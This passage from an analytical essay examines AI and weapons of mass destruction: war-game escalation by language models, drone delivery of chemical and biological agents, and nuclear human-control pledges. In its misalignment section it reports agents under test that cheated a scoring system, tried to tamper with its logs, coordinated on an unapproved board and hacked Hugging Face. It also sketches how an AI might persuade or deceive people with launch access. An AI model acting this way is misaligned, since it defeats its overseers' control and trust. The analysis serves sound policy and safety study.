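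Jensen and colleagues asked models each question five times, with the options in random order, and found that their answers could change. For 24% of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option, either a threat or a strike, in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Across all the models, nuclear options were also more common when the models were advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when they were advising the United States (10%). Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies.

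People are inconsistent as well. In the survey described earlier, support for a nuclear strike rose when participants were also shown a much larger strike as an option. The studies don't show whether models are less consistent than experts would be, but they do show that a government could not learn much about a model from one good answer, and that a test might miss a problem that appears only with different wording or in another language.

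### From a game to a real arsenal

Payne, like Singer, does not expect models to take command of nuclear weapons. He says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" and that the concern is AI advising the people who make decisions.

Other critics question what the games measure. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses the alarming headlines these experiments have produced. According to *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026), Panda and Reddie argue that real war games are useful because they reveal how people think under pressure, and that a model's behaviour in a simulated crisis lacks this value. A model's moves may instead reflect the strategy books and stories in its training data, as well as the rules of the game. Payne's rules rewarded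 aggression directly, and a game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn.

This criticism is a strong reason not to use the 95% figure to predict real behaviour. It offers less reassurance about a real crisis, which would also reach a model as text, with goals that somebody had written. A government that told its system to avoid defeat at all costs might unintentionally recreate the conditions of the game. Good behaviour in a test is not very reassuring either, especially if models can tell they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) addresses this problem, where alignment means that an AI system pursues the aims its makers intended.

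Developers could also train models to be more restrained. Claude's behaviour in the benchmark and in Touchent's English tests shows that some models already are, at least in some settings. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes greatly reduced escalation in an earlier war game without retraining the model. But Payne's results suggest that such restraint can depend on the situation. GPT-5.2 was cautious when it always had another turn, but much less so when a deadline made defeat final. Payne thinks its training may have raised the level of pressure at which it would use nuclear weapons without ruling out their use, though the study could not test this.

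Restraint would also make a machine less useful for deterrence. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models, partly because they learned that they could escalate without much response. A model that reliably refused to kill civilians might also refuse to retaliate. Fixed rules would avoid that problem but would bring back the danger that the machine acts on a false alarm.

### Systems that pursue aims of their own

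A misaligned system pursues aims that its owners did not give it, whereas the systems discussed so far mostly try to follow their instructions, even if they do it badly. Misalignment is the $p_{\text{new}}$ in the earlier calculation, a pathway to use that might not exist under human control. Maas and colleagues treat it as separate from the six routes described earlier and warn that it could be especially serious in a military setting.

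An AI system can be misaligned without aiming to hurt anyone. Developers train AI partly by rewarding measurable results, and a system can learn to pursue those results instead of what its developers wanted. For example, a warning system rewarded only for catching attacks might learn to call almost everything an attack.

The nearest human equivalent is a disloyal officer. Armed forces screen for disloyalty partly by investigating a person's history, friends and debts, but this works less well on software, which has none of these.

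In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' behaviour, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which agents coordinated on a message board nobody had approved. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

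The agents seem to have been trying to get a better score. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and even tried to tamper with its logs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI originally said the agents were after the test's solutions. The article also says that METR has recorded dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

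This is good evidence that AI agents can work together to exceed their instructions, but the incident was very different from a nuclear launch. The agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to their assigned task. Their target was a company connected to the internet. Governments keep launch systems largely separate from public networks and require valid codes, and usually people to act on them. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents were trying to injure anyone.

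Copies of one model may not supervise each other well, because they tend to make the same mistakes and may also share a hidden aim. More than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack, so a second agent would have been a poor guard against the first. If a government replaced the two officers needed for a launch with copies of one model, it could lose nearly all the protection that requiring two people provides.

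One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get. It does seem fair to call it a major warning shot. Whether it will be the last depends on how quickly AI becomes able to hide such behaviour, and we can't tell that from one incident that investigators did uncover.

### RAND's study of human extinction

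In a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at RAND looked for plausible ways AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate.

The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even if AI set off all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would very probably survive because humans are so numerous and widely spread. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer considers pandemics a greater threat than the other two but thinks extinction by any route is highly unlikely.

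According to the study, to cause human extinction an AI system would have to adopt that goal, gain control of important physical systems, persuade people to help it or hide its actions from them, and keep running after its human maintainers were gone. The Sociable summarises a related conclusion, that AI could cause great devastation if people programmed it to do so, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make the decisions.

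Extinction is a very high threshold for comparing weapons. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would not meet it, but would still be by far the worst disaster in human history. RAND's findings are therefore only slightly reassuring about how much harm AI could do with these weapons. RAND's list of what an AI would need to cause extinction is more useful, because most of it applies to smaller catastrophes too. A system that set out to start a nuclear war would still need control of the weapons or help from people who had it, though it might not need to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. The parts of the study about AI's abilities may also be out of date, unlike those about fallout, because AI has become much better at acting on its own since 2025.

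### Access and persuasion

A common reply to fears of misaligned AI is that a system cannot use a payload it cannot access, and that governments can simply deny it access.

The counter-reply is that a machine could persuade or deceive someone who does have access. Let $m$ be the chance that a powerful AI system comes to want a nuclear attack, $a$ the chance that it can order one directly, and $d$ the chance that, if it cannot, it gets people to order one. Then

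$$P(\text{attack}) = m\left[a + (1-a)d\right]$$

Giving the system direct control makes an attack 100 times as likely as keeping people in charge if $d$ is 1%, but only five times as likely if $d$ is 20%. As AI gets better at influencing people, keeping them in control protects less. The gap between autonomous and human-controlled weapons narrows because the human-controlled ones become more dangerous.

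Nobody knows the value of $d$, but there are some reasons to take it seriously. Payne's models often misled their opponents. When Claude chose actions scored between 200 and 500, 70% of them were more aggressive than it had announced. The opponents were other models in a game that allowed bluffing, so this shows that the models can mislead, not that they tend to deceive their owners. Noor Al-Sibai reports in Futurism that some nuclear deterrence experts fear leaders could come to rely on AI so heavily that they would launch on its instructions. The chatbot error that reportedly sent US aircraft towards a Chinese ship involved no deception, but people still acted on it.

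Singer doubts that leaders would follow AI advice against their own judgement, but an AI that persuaded them would change that judgement. A better reason to doubt that an AI adviser could start a nuclear war is that doing so usually takes more than a convincing argument. Officers at several command centres would also be checking radar and satellite data, as they did during the 1979 false alarm. A misaligned adviser would have to explain why the sensors showed no attack. That would be much easier if the same AI system, or a copy of it, also processed the sensor data.

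## How the answer differs for chemical, biological and radiological weapons

To start a nuclear war, a machine would have to get past launch codes, officers and sensors that showed no attack. Chemical, biological and radiological weapons have less elaborate safeguards, but governments also have less reason to let a machine decide when to use them. The main argument for automatic nuclear retaliation is that an attack could destroy a country's leaders and missiles within half an hour. A chemical attack would leave missile silos standing, and a biological one might take days to cause its first symptoms, so the victim could find out what had happened and still retaliate.

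In the earlier example of a nuclear warning during a crisis, a leader who would probably lose the ability to retaliate by waiting had reason to launch at once if retaliating mattered more than about 6 times as much as avoiding a mistaken war. If waiting leaves a 99% chance of being able to retaliate, retaliating would have to matter more than about 570 times as much. Hardly any leader would value retaliation that highly, and no government is known to have built a chemical or biological version of Perimeter.

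With chemical, biological and radiological weapons, a machine is more likely to take over delivery and release than the decision to attack. A person would order the attack, and software might then choose where and when to release the payload.

### Chemical weapons

A chemical weapon releases a fixed amount of material, which spreads, thins out and eventually breaks down. After the release, neither a person nor a machine can control where the material goes. In War on the Rocks' *Drones of Mass Destruction*, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek give the example of a 1968 accident during a test run by people, when the wind carried nerve agent from a US Army testing ground in Utah to a nearby farm, where it killed thousands of sheep.

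Delegation could matter more in an attack with many releases. According to Kallenborn, chemical weapons caused more than 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including about 90,000 deaths. Those casualties came from many separate attacks over several years, and commanders could have stopped after any of them. If one program coordinated hundreds of releases within a few minutes, people would have far fewer chances to stop the attack.

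A shared program could also turn a small fault into a large accident. Suppose 100 drones each have a 1% chance of releasing their payload in the wrong place. If a different person controls each drone and their mistakes are independent, there will be one mistaken release on average, and more than five would be very unlikely. If all 100 drones run the same software and always fail together, there is a 99% chance of no mistaken releases and a 1% chance of 100. The average is the same, but a large accident is much more likely with the shared software.

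Coordination by machine also reduces the number of people an attack needs. If an attack needs 50 operators and each has a 2% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that nobody reports it is about 36%. With two operators, it is 96%. This would most benefit governments and groups whose own members might object.

Distance from the victims may make it easier for an operator to kill, but being close is a weak safeguard. Ikuo Hayashi, a doctor who took part in Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, later described hesitating when he looked at the passengers around him, but he released the sarin anyway. Distance also doesn't make operators indifferent. Kallenborn cites a RAND study in which about a third of the US Air Force drone operators in its focus groups showed signs of burnout, though workload may explain much of that. Remote control already creates this distance, and full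 autonomy adds to it mainly because the operator may never see who was at the target.

The effect on attribution is mixed. Kallenborn notes that a drone's operator can be far from the attack and so hard to find. But a large swarm is noisy and conspicuous, and some of its drones will probably fall and give investigators evidence. Full autonomy would remove the radio link that investigators might trace, but it would leave software in the wreckage for them to examine.

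### Chemical agents dropped by drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the largest record of drones delivering chemical agents. According to *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026), Ukrainian investigators concluded that a Russian drone dropped a grenade containing CS, a common tear gas, on a border-guard post in the Dnipropetrovsk region on 20 September 2024. Police use CS legally, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bans it as a method of warfare.

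Laboratories working for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees that treaty, confirmed CS in samples from the attack. A second OPCW report, in February 2025, confirmed a chemical agent in three October 2024 incidents in the same region, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Ukraine* (2025). Laboratories have also found traces of CS on drone parts.

Ukraine's own count is far higher. Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW (2025) said that the defence ministry had reported more than 9,905 cases between February 2023 and June 2025, and that 2,591 service members had sought medical care. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents* (Fenbert, 2026) cites 14,000 cases from a Ukrainian report published in November 2026. If Ukraine counted cases the same way throughout, the rate fell after June 2025 from about 340 a month to about 250. These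 figures don't show how many of the attacks used drones, because they include grenades reportedly thrown by hand and most cases in the 2025 count involved munitions of an unspecified type.

The OPCW has identified the chemical in some of these incidents but has not ruled on who used it. Ukraine's investigation of the September attack blamed Russia, and the OPCW found that Ukraine's procedures met its standards. Russia denies using banned chemical munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that Russia's envoy said the investigation relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. This disputed attribution of a single attack took more than two years.

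The evidence strongly suggests that people controlled these attacks. The UK delegation to the OPCW (2024) described a video, presented by a reporter for the Russian broadcaster RT, of Russian forces dropping a gas grenade on Ukrainian troops. Chemistry World reports that the British government has said Russian forces openly admitted using chemical weapons. In November 2026, Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander as a suspect. They allege that he planned and ordered attacks in which troops dropped at least seven CS grenades, but no court has tested the allegation.

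The attacks also seem to have had an ordinary military purpose. The US State Department, in a statement quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine war*, accused Russia of using a choking agent as well as tear gas, and said Russia was probably trying to drive Ukrainian troops out of fortified positions. Soldiers could then attack them with conventional weapons. None of these accounts describes a drone that chose its own target, and any autonomy was probably limited to flying the aircraft.

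This record supports the human-decision view, because people apparently used banned weapons thousands of times without needing a machine to decide. But tear gas rarely kills, so the record is much weaker evidence of what commanders would do with a payload that could kill thousands, or of how an autonomous system carrying one would behave.

### Biological weapons

A contagious pathogen differs from the other payloads because it multiplies. If a release infects $c$ people and each case infects $R$ others on average, then

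$$\text{new cases in generation } n = c \times R^n$$

With $R = 2$, a release that infected ten people would lead to about 10,000 new cases in the tenth generation if nothing slowed the spread. These people would have caught the disease from someone else, so neither an officer nor a machine could have spared them by aiming more carefully. Cutting the number of initial infections from 100 to 10 would delay the epidemic by only three or four generations.

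Other people can still limit the harm. If isolation, vaccines or other health measures bring $R$ below 1, the outbreak will die out. But whoever released the pathogen could not call off the attack after learning that it was a mistake.

Autonomy can therefore affect the harm from a contagious pathogen only before its release. One danger is that fear of infection, which can deter a person from releasing a pathogen, would not deter a misaligned AI system. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that biological weapons are poor deterrents partly because they threaten the countries that use them. A leader who orders their use puts his own family at risk.

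Not everyone fears infection, though. Kallenborn mentions RISE, a radical environmental group that sought biological weapons to kill most of humanity so that its own members could repopulate the Earth. Aum Shinrikyo also sought biological weapons to cause mass death. Fear of infection probably restrains governments more than it restrains groups like these.

Automating the response to a biological attack would be a particularly bad idea. Natural outbreaks are common and deliberate ones very rare, so a program that treated unusual outbreaks as attacks would nearly always be wrong. An investigation might take weeks, but retaliation would still be possible afterwards. Using AI to detect outbreaks and alert doctors is less dangerous, because a false alarm would usually waste some laboratory time rather than start a war.

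A misaligned system would also need access to a pathogen. Giving an AI system authority over a laboratory that held one could therefore be dangerous, even if nobody thought of the laboratory as a weapon. Its owners might lack the safeguards against misuse that armed forces have for warheads.

Biological weapons that do not spread disease from person to person are more like chemical weapons. The number of victims depends mainly on the release, so a machine's choice of target could make a large difference. Symptoms would still take time to appear, so an attacker might carry out several releases before anyone noticed the first.

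### Radiological weapons

Because radiological weapons cannot easily cause mass casualties, Kallenborn separates them from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They have no blast or heat comparable to a nuclear weapon's, and radioactive material doesn't multiply as pathogens do. Spreading the same amount over a larger area exposes more people but gives each a lower dose, and people can usually move away. The main damage may be economic, if a port or city centre has to close for a long clean-up.

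These limits apply whether a person or a machine releases the material. An autonomous aircraft might deliver it to a place that an attacker could not reach in person, but it could not make a payload that would kill a few people kill a million. Delegation might raise the probability $p$ of an attack in the sum at the start, but the harm $h$ would stay relatively low.

The reaction to a radiological attack could add to the harm. People might panic, or a government might mistake the contamination for the result of a nuclear explosion. Seismic and other sensors would show that there had been no nuclear explosion. A retaliation system that responded to radiation alone could launch a strike in response to a nuclear attack that never happened, though Perimeter reportedly used other kinds of sensor too.

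### When a drone swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction

Autonomy might also turn drones carrying ordinary explosives into a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn defines a drone swarm as a group of drones that communicate and adjust their behaviour to one another, which excludes a hundred drones that people steer separately. A person can still approve each of a swarm's attacks, but Kallenborn expects this to become impractical as swarms grow, because one operator cannot follow hundreds of cameras and a separate operator for each drone would cost too much.

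Kallenborn tests swarms against three features that set weapons of mass destruction apart from conventional ones.

| Feature | Armed swarm, people choose targets | Armed swarm, fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Can it kill on a mass scale? | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if large enough |
| Is it likely to kill indiscriminately? | No more than other long-range weapons | Yes, with current technology |
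| Does it harm people in an unusual way, such as by disease? | No | No |

Only the fully autonomous swarm passes two of the tests, so Kallenborn counts it as a weapon of mass destruction. His argument depends heavily on the weapon being unable to tell soldiers from civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually make this distinction better than people, partly because they do not feel fear and can risk holding their fire. Kallenborn accepted that this could happen but did not expect it soon.

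Under this classification, a software update that improved target recognition could therefore turn a weapon of mass destruction into a conventional weapon without any change to its explosives. Better recognition could also help a government that wanted to kill civilians. Kallenborn himself warns that autonomous swarms might appeal to governments planning genocide, because they could pick out people by visible ethnic features. A swarm used in that way would be no less terrible for distinguishing accurately between targets.

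Kallenborn also points out that a self-targeting weapon is harder to confine if it can move. An automatic gun fixed to the Antarctic ice threatens almost nobody, but one on wheels could wander into a research station. A cloud of chemical agent can drift even if the weapon that released it never moves, so confining the weapon to a battlefield would not be enough to confine its effects.

Swarms would probably be poor substitutes for nuclear deterrents, since an enemy could use nets, jamming, guns or other drones against them. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, the summary of a talk by Kallenborn, compares swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly low-yield nuclear ones. That seems a more reasonable comparison than one with large nuclear arsenals.

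None of this shows that autonomy makes a given chemical or biological agent more dangerous. Kallenborn writes that arming a swarm with such an agent "does not change the nature of the WMD agent", even if the swarm is fully autonomous.

### Swarms carrying chemical or biological payloads

A swarm could still change how well an agent reaches people, and how willing governments are to use it. Kallenborn and Bleek argue that swarms could make chemical and biological weapons more reliable and more selective. Unreliability and harm to bystanders are two of the main reasons armed forces and the public reject these weapons. If swarms reduced both problems, more states might want the weapons, and moral opposition to them might weaken.

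Greater precision could increase the total harm by tempting leaders to use chemical weapons more often. Suppose that a country has a 2% chance per decade of suffering a chemical attack that would kill 10,000 people, which gives 200 expected deaths per decade. If a more selective weapon killed 4,000 people per attack but raised the chance of an attack to 6%, the expected deaths would rise to 240.

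Kallenborn and Bleek don't claim that this will happen, and note that international law, public opinion and political leaders may continue to limit these weapons. They also describe how swarms could help defenders detect an agent, map the contaminated area and clean it up, though they think attackers would gain more. They reach nearly the opposite conclusion for nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is already so destructive that better delivery would change little, whereas swarms that could stop missiles or find submarines might upset deterrence.

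Most of the danger they describe would remain if a person approved every release, because it comes from drones that share information and deliver a payload more effectively. These abilities make the weapon more attractive to the people deciding whether to use it. This fits the human-decision view better than the delegation-risk view. Full autonomy would add the shared faults described above and remove people who might refuse.

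### Whether swarms rival existing means of mass killing

Maas and colleagues base their doubts about swarms armed with ordinary explosives partly on cost. They discuss an estimate that a swarm able to cause 100,000 casualties might cost $40 million, assuming very cheap drones and a 50% success rate. Estimates for a single North Korean nuclear warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. On these figures, a swarm would not be dramatically more expensive than a warhead, but a state that already had nuclear weapons would have little reason to switch.

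They also doubted that factories could make enough armed drones, citing a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete. Ukraine alone reported making about two million drones in 2024, most of them small and cheap. Limited supply is therefore a much weaker objection than it was, although most of these drones still needed a human pilot.

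In July 2026, Choussat argued in the newsletter AI Frontiers, and on the forum LessWrong, that small drones could already, or very nearly, kill on a mass scale. An attacker who wanted to kill civilians indiscriminately would need much less sophisticated drones than an army does, because battlefield drones have to tell friends from enemies and get past soldiers who are ready for them. Choussat thinks a large enough swarm could besiege a whole city, and that most of the deaths might come later, when survivors could not get food or medical care.

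Choussat also explains why a government might prefer such a swarm to older weapons. Chemical weapons cause great fear but cannot easily threaten a whole city, and biological weapons are slow and might spread back to the attacker. A swarm could do great damage to one city without the harm spreading beyond it. If this is right, a state able to build one might not want a chemical or biological payload.

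The two positions are closer than they first appear. Maas and colleagues are asking about a million deaths or more, and they accept that swarms could eventually cause mass casualties in cities, while Choussat is mainly concerned with attacks on single cities. Killing a million people would also be difficult because, by Choussat's own account, 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. If the same were true in an attack on civilians and each successful drone killed one person, a million deaths would take four million drones. The real number might be lower because civilians are less well defended than soldiers, but nobody has attempted such an attack.

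Choussat is probably right that software is becoming less of an obstacle. The claim that an attack on a whole city is nearly practical is harder to assess, because such an attack would depend on many parts working together under conditions nobody has tested. Defenders would also adapt once they recognised the threat, though Choussat argues that protecting an entire city would be very hard.

### Whether autonomy gives small groups more access

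A small group needs both a payload and a way to deliver it to carry out a mass attack, and autonomy mainly helps with delivery. Maas and colleagues make a similar point when they say that giving each drone a more powerful weapon would "simply make the ordnance the bottleneck".

Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard it can be to make and deliver these weapons. The group had large funds, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It bought two remote-controlled helicopters, reportedly to spray chemical agents, but crashed them in trials. Its biological weapons programme is not known to have killed anyone. On its leaders' orders, members released sarin in person on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people. People controlled every important step of that attack. Better drones might have allowed the group to attack more people, but they would not have given it a working biological weapon.

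Drones have become much easier to use since then. Kallenborn reports that the Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul, and Kallenborn and Bleek say the group has shown interest in using drones for chemical and biological attacks. In 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria, apparently without communicating with one another. True swarms are harder to build. Kallenborn later wrote in *Swarming Drones* that they need a strong industrial base, which favours states.

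As an invented example, suppose a group has a 1% chance of obtaining an effective payload and, if it does, a 20% chance of delivering it. Its chance of overcoming both obstacles is 0.2%.

| Situation | Obtains payload | Delivers it | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without autonomous drones | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| With autonomous drones | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |
| With drones, but stricter control of materials | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% |

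Autonomy triples the risk here, a serious increase, but the chance of an attack cannot exceed the chance of obtaining the payload. Strict control of materials would therefore remain valuable even if delivery became easy. The chances of obtaining and delivering a payload may not be independent, because a group that expected easy delivery might try harder to get a payload.

For a contagious pathogen, better delivery would add even less, since infected people do most of the spreading. AI might also help people obtain a payload by giving them knowledge they lack. That could be a larger danger than autonomous delivery, but it would exist even if a person controlled every weapon.

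### The four payloads compared

Delegating control to a machine matters most when its error can start an attack that people would have prevented, and when stopping the machine could still prevent most of the harm. A nuclear missile can be stopped only before launch. A chemical attack may be stoppable before each release, but an attack with a contagious pathogen cannot be stopped after the first infections.

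| Payload | Where control ends | Can anyone stop it once begun? | What delegation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | At launch for a ballistic missile, later for a crewed bomber | Not after a missile launch, though leaders can still hold back further weapons | Launches caused by false alarms, and the loss of officers who might refuse |
| Chemical | At each release, after which the wind carries the agent | Operators can stop further releases but cannot recall the agent | Faults shared by many drones, and fewer people who might refuse or report the plan |
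| Biological | At release; a contagious pathogen then spreads from person to person | The attacker cannot, but health measures may slow or end an outbreak | Errors or hostile aims before release, and almost nothing afterwards if the pathogen is contagious |
| Radiological | At release, after which contamination may remain for years | Nobody can recall the material, but people can leave and clean up | Easier delivery, with harm still limited by the payload |

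## Rules that require human control

Delegating control to a machine adds the most risk where the machine's mistake could start a nuclear attack that nobody could then stop. People who worry about delegation therefore want governments to promise that a person will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and several nuclear powers have made that promise. Such a promise is less urgent for chemical and biological weapons, because treaties already ban them whether a person or a machine controls them.

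### What nuclear powers have promised

In a joint paper to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Britain also promised, in its defence AI strategy that June, to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it used AI. In its Nuclear Posture Review that October, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

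The word "informing" makes the joint promise and the American one much broader than a promise that covers only the decision. A president who orders a strike because a program wrongly reported an attack has kept the narrower promise, since the president still made the decision in person. The 2022 wording also requires people to take part in assessing the warning. It does not say how much they have to do, so an officer who only reads the computer's assessment aloud arguably counts as involved.

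In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed more narrowly to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement included China, but it does not cover how leaders learn of an attack or limit how early a person may decide. A supporter of Lowther and McGiffin's American dead hand could argue that a president who chose the responses in peacetime, months before an attack, had controlled the decision.

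Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One safeguard is the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. An automatic launch would skip that action even if the president had approved it in advance. But the section only states policy, and it does not directly address the analysis that leads a president to decide. In 2023 some members of Congress proposed a firmer rule that would have banned spending federal money on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control.

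| Commitment | What people must control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing a decision and carrying it out | How much involvement is enough |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning and assessment, and how early a person may decide |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | The carrying out of a president's decision | Warning, assessment and advice |
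| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The whole nuclear command system | What counts as control or oversight |

The first three commitments last only as long as governments want them to. In February 2023 US diplomats included the nuclear promise in an early version of a declaration on military AI that they hoped other countries would join, but dropped it from the final version that November. The understanding with Xi is not a treaty, and Biden left office two months after making it.

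AI is doing more of the work that informs nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, including the analysis of "vast data streams". This is consistent with the 2022 promise if people check the analysis properly, but outsiders cannot know whether they do. Kimball also worries that speed could weaken human oversight of the war plans, which would leave a president choosing freely among options that nobody had examined closely.

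### Why nuclear powers rejected a UN resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies affirming that command systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It is not legally binding.

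No nuclear-armed state voted for it. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The American, British and French votes look surprising given the 2022 promise. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that the three governments objected because the resolution did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. They were right that it mentions no opportunities there, where AI might, for example, help identify a faulty sensor, though it does mention some in disarmament, such as better verification. China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked nuclear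 risks from AI outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose about them. Russia objected on procedural grounds, considering a General Assembly debate premature because the nuclear powers had not yet discussed the matter among themselves.

The stated reasons may be incomplete. The resolution asks for more than the three allies had promised, because it covers entire command systems and not just the actions critical to a decision. It also asks nuclear powers to put their policies into practice and tell international forums how they do so, although this is voluntary. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour.

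Britain and France probably had a narrower objection than the United States did. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists both as sponsors of a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against that one too, although it had supported a similar text a year earlier. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the broader resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" for AI. A government worried about that was unlikely to welcome international scrutiny of its nuclear forces.

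The votes suggest that these governments are willing to make a promise in their own words but do not want other countries to define it or ask how they are keeping it. The votes are poor evidence that any of these governments wants a machine to launch its weapons.

The resolution's wording also has a gap. Mennesson and Harjani take AI in nuclear command to mean systems trained on large datasets, as opposed to ones that follow pre-programmed rules. On that reading, the request that systems not start a launch by themselves would not cover a computer running a few fixed rules, as an automatic version of Perimeter could have done. The resolution's general demand for human control would still cover such a computer. Biden and Xi's wording avoids the problem because human control over the decision rules out leaving it to any machine, however simple.

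The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026. That let countries without nuclear weapons raise it again in the First Committee, which discusses disarmament. The NPT's review conferences, the latest due in 2026, are less suited to producing a rule. They work by consensus, so any of the five recognised nuclear powers can block a text. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea says it has left.

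### The Geneva talks

Separate talks on autonomous weapons in general take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 its members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and the decision leaves open whether any rules will be binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Every CCW member has a veto. Support is broader in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto and 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on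 autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group that has been pressing for a treaty.

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on basic elements that the new talks can build on, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. These elements probably don't cover weapons of mass destruction. The group's earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. That wording doesn't mention the payload, so it would include a drone that chose its own victims and sprayed them with nerve agent, but a phrase in brackets, which states had not settled, would limit the definition to the scope of the CCW, which covers conventional weapons. In the United Nations' transcript of a September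 meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair describes the final definition as "within the framework of the CCW".

Even without this limit, the definition, like the Pentagon's, would miss a computer that decided a war had begun and launched missiles at targets officers had chosen years earlier. Bruun and colleagues describe long arguments about the word "identify", but neither side's position would bring such a computer under the definition. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to keep the word, partly so that the rules would not apply to guided missiles, while New Zealand, Switzerland, Britain and others thought that selecting a target already included identifying it.

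In other respects the 2025 draft is far more detailed than any of the nuclear pledges. It calls on governments to limit the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, where and for how long it operates, and how many attacks it can make by itself. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. People must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must be able to disable or destroy itself. Governments should also take steps against automation bias. A similar deactivation rule would be very useful for Russia's Poseidon and Burevestnik, which could travel for many hours after a mistaken launch.

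The final elements appear to be weaker. Austria's delegate told the September meeting that a few delegations had demanded large changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey accepts the report on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of human control. Under that approach, a government could follow the rules with officers who investigated every warning or with an officer who approved whatever appeared on the screen.

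### Kallenborn's tiers of risk

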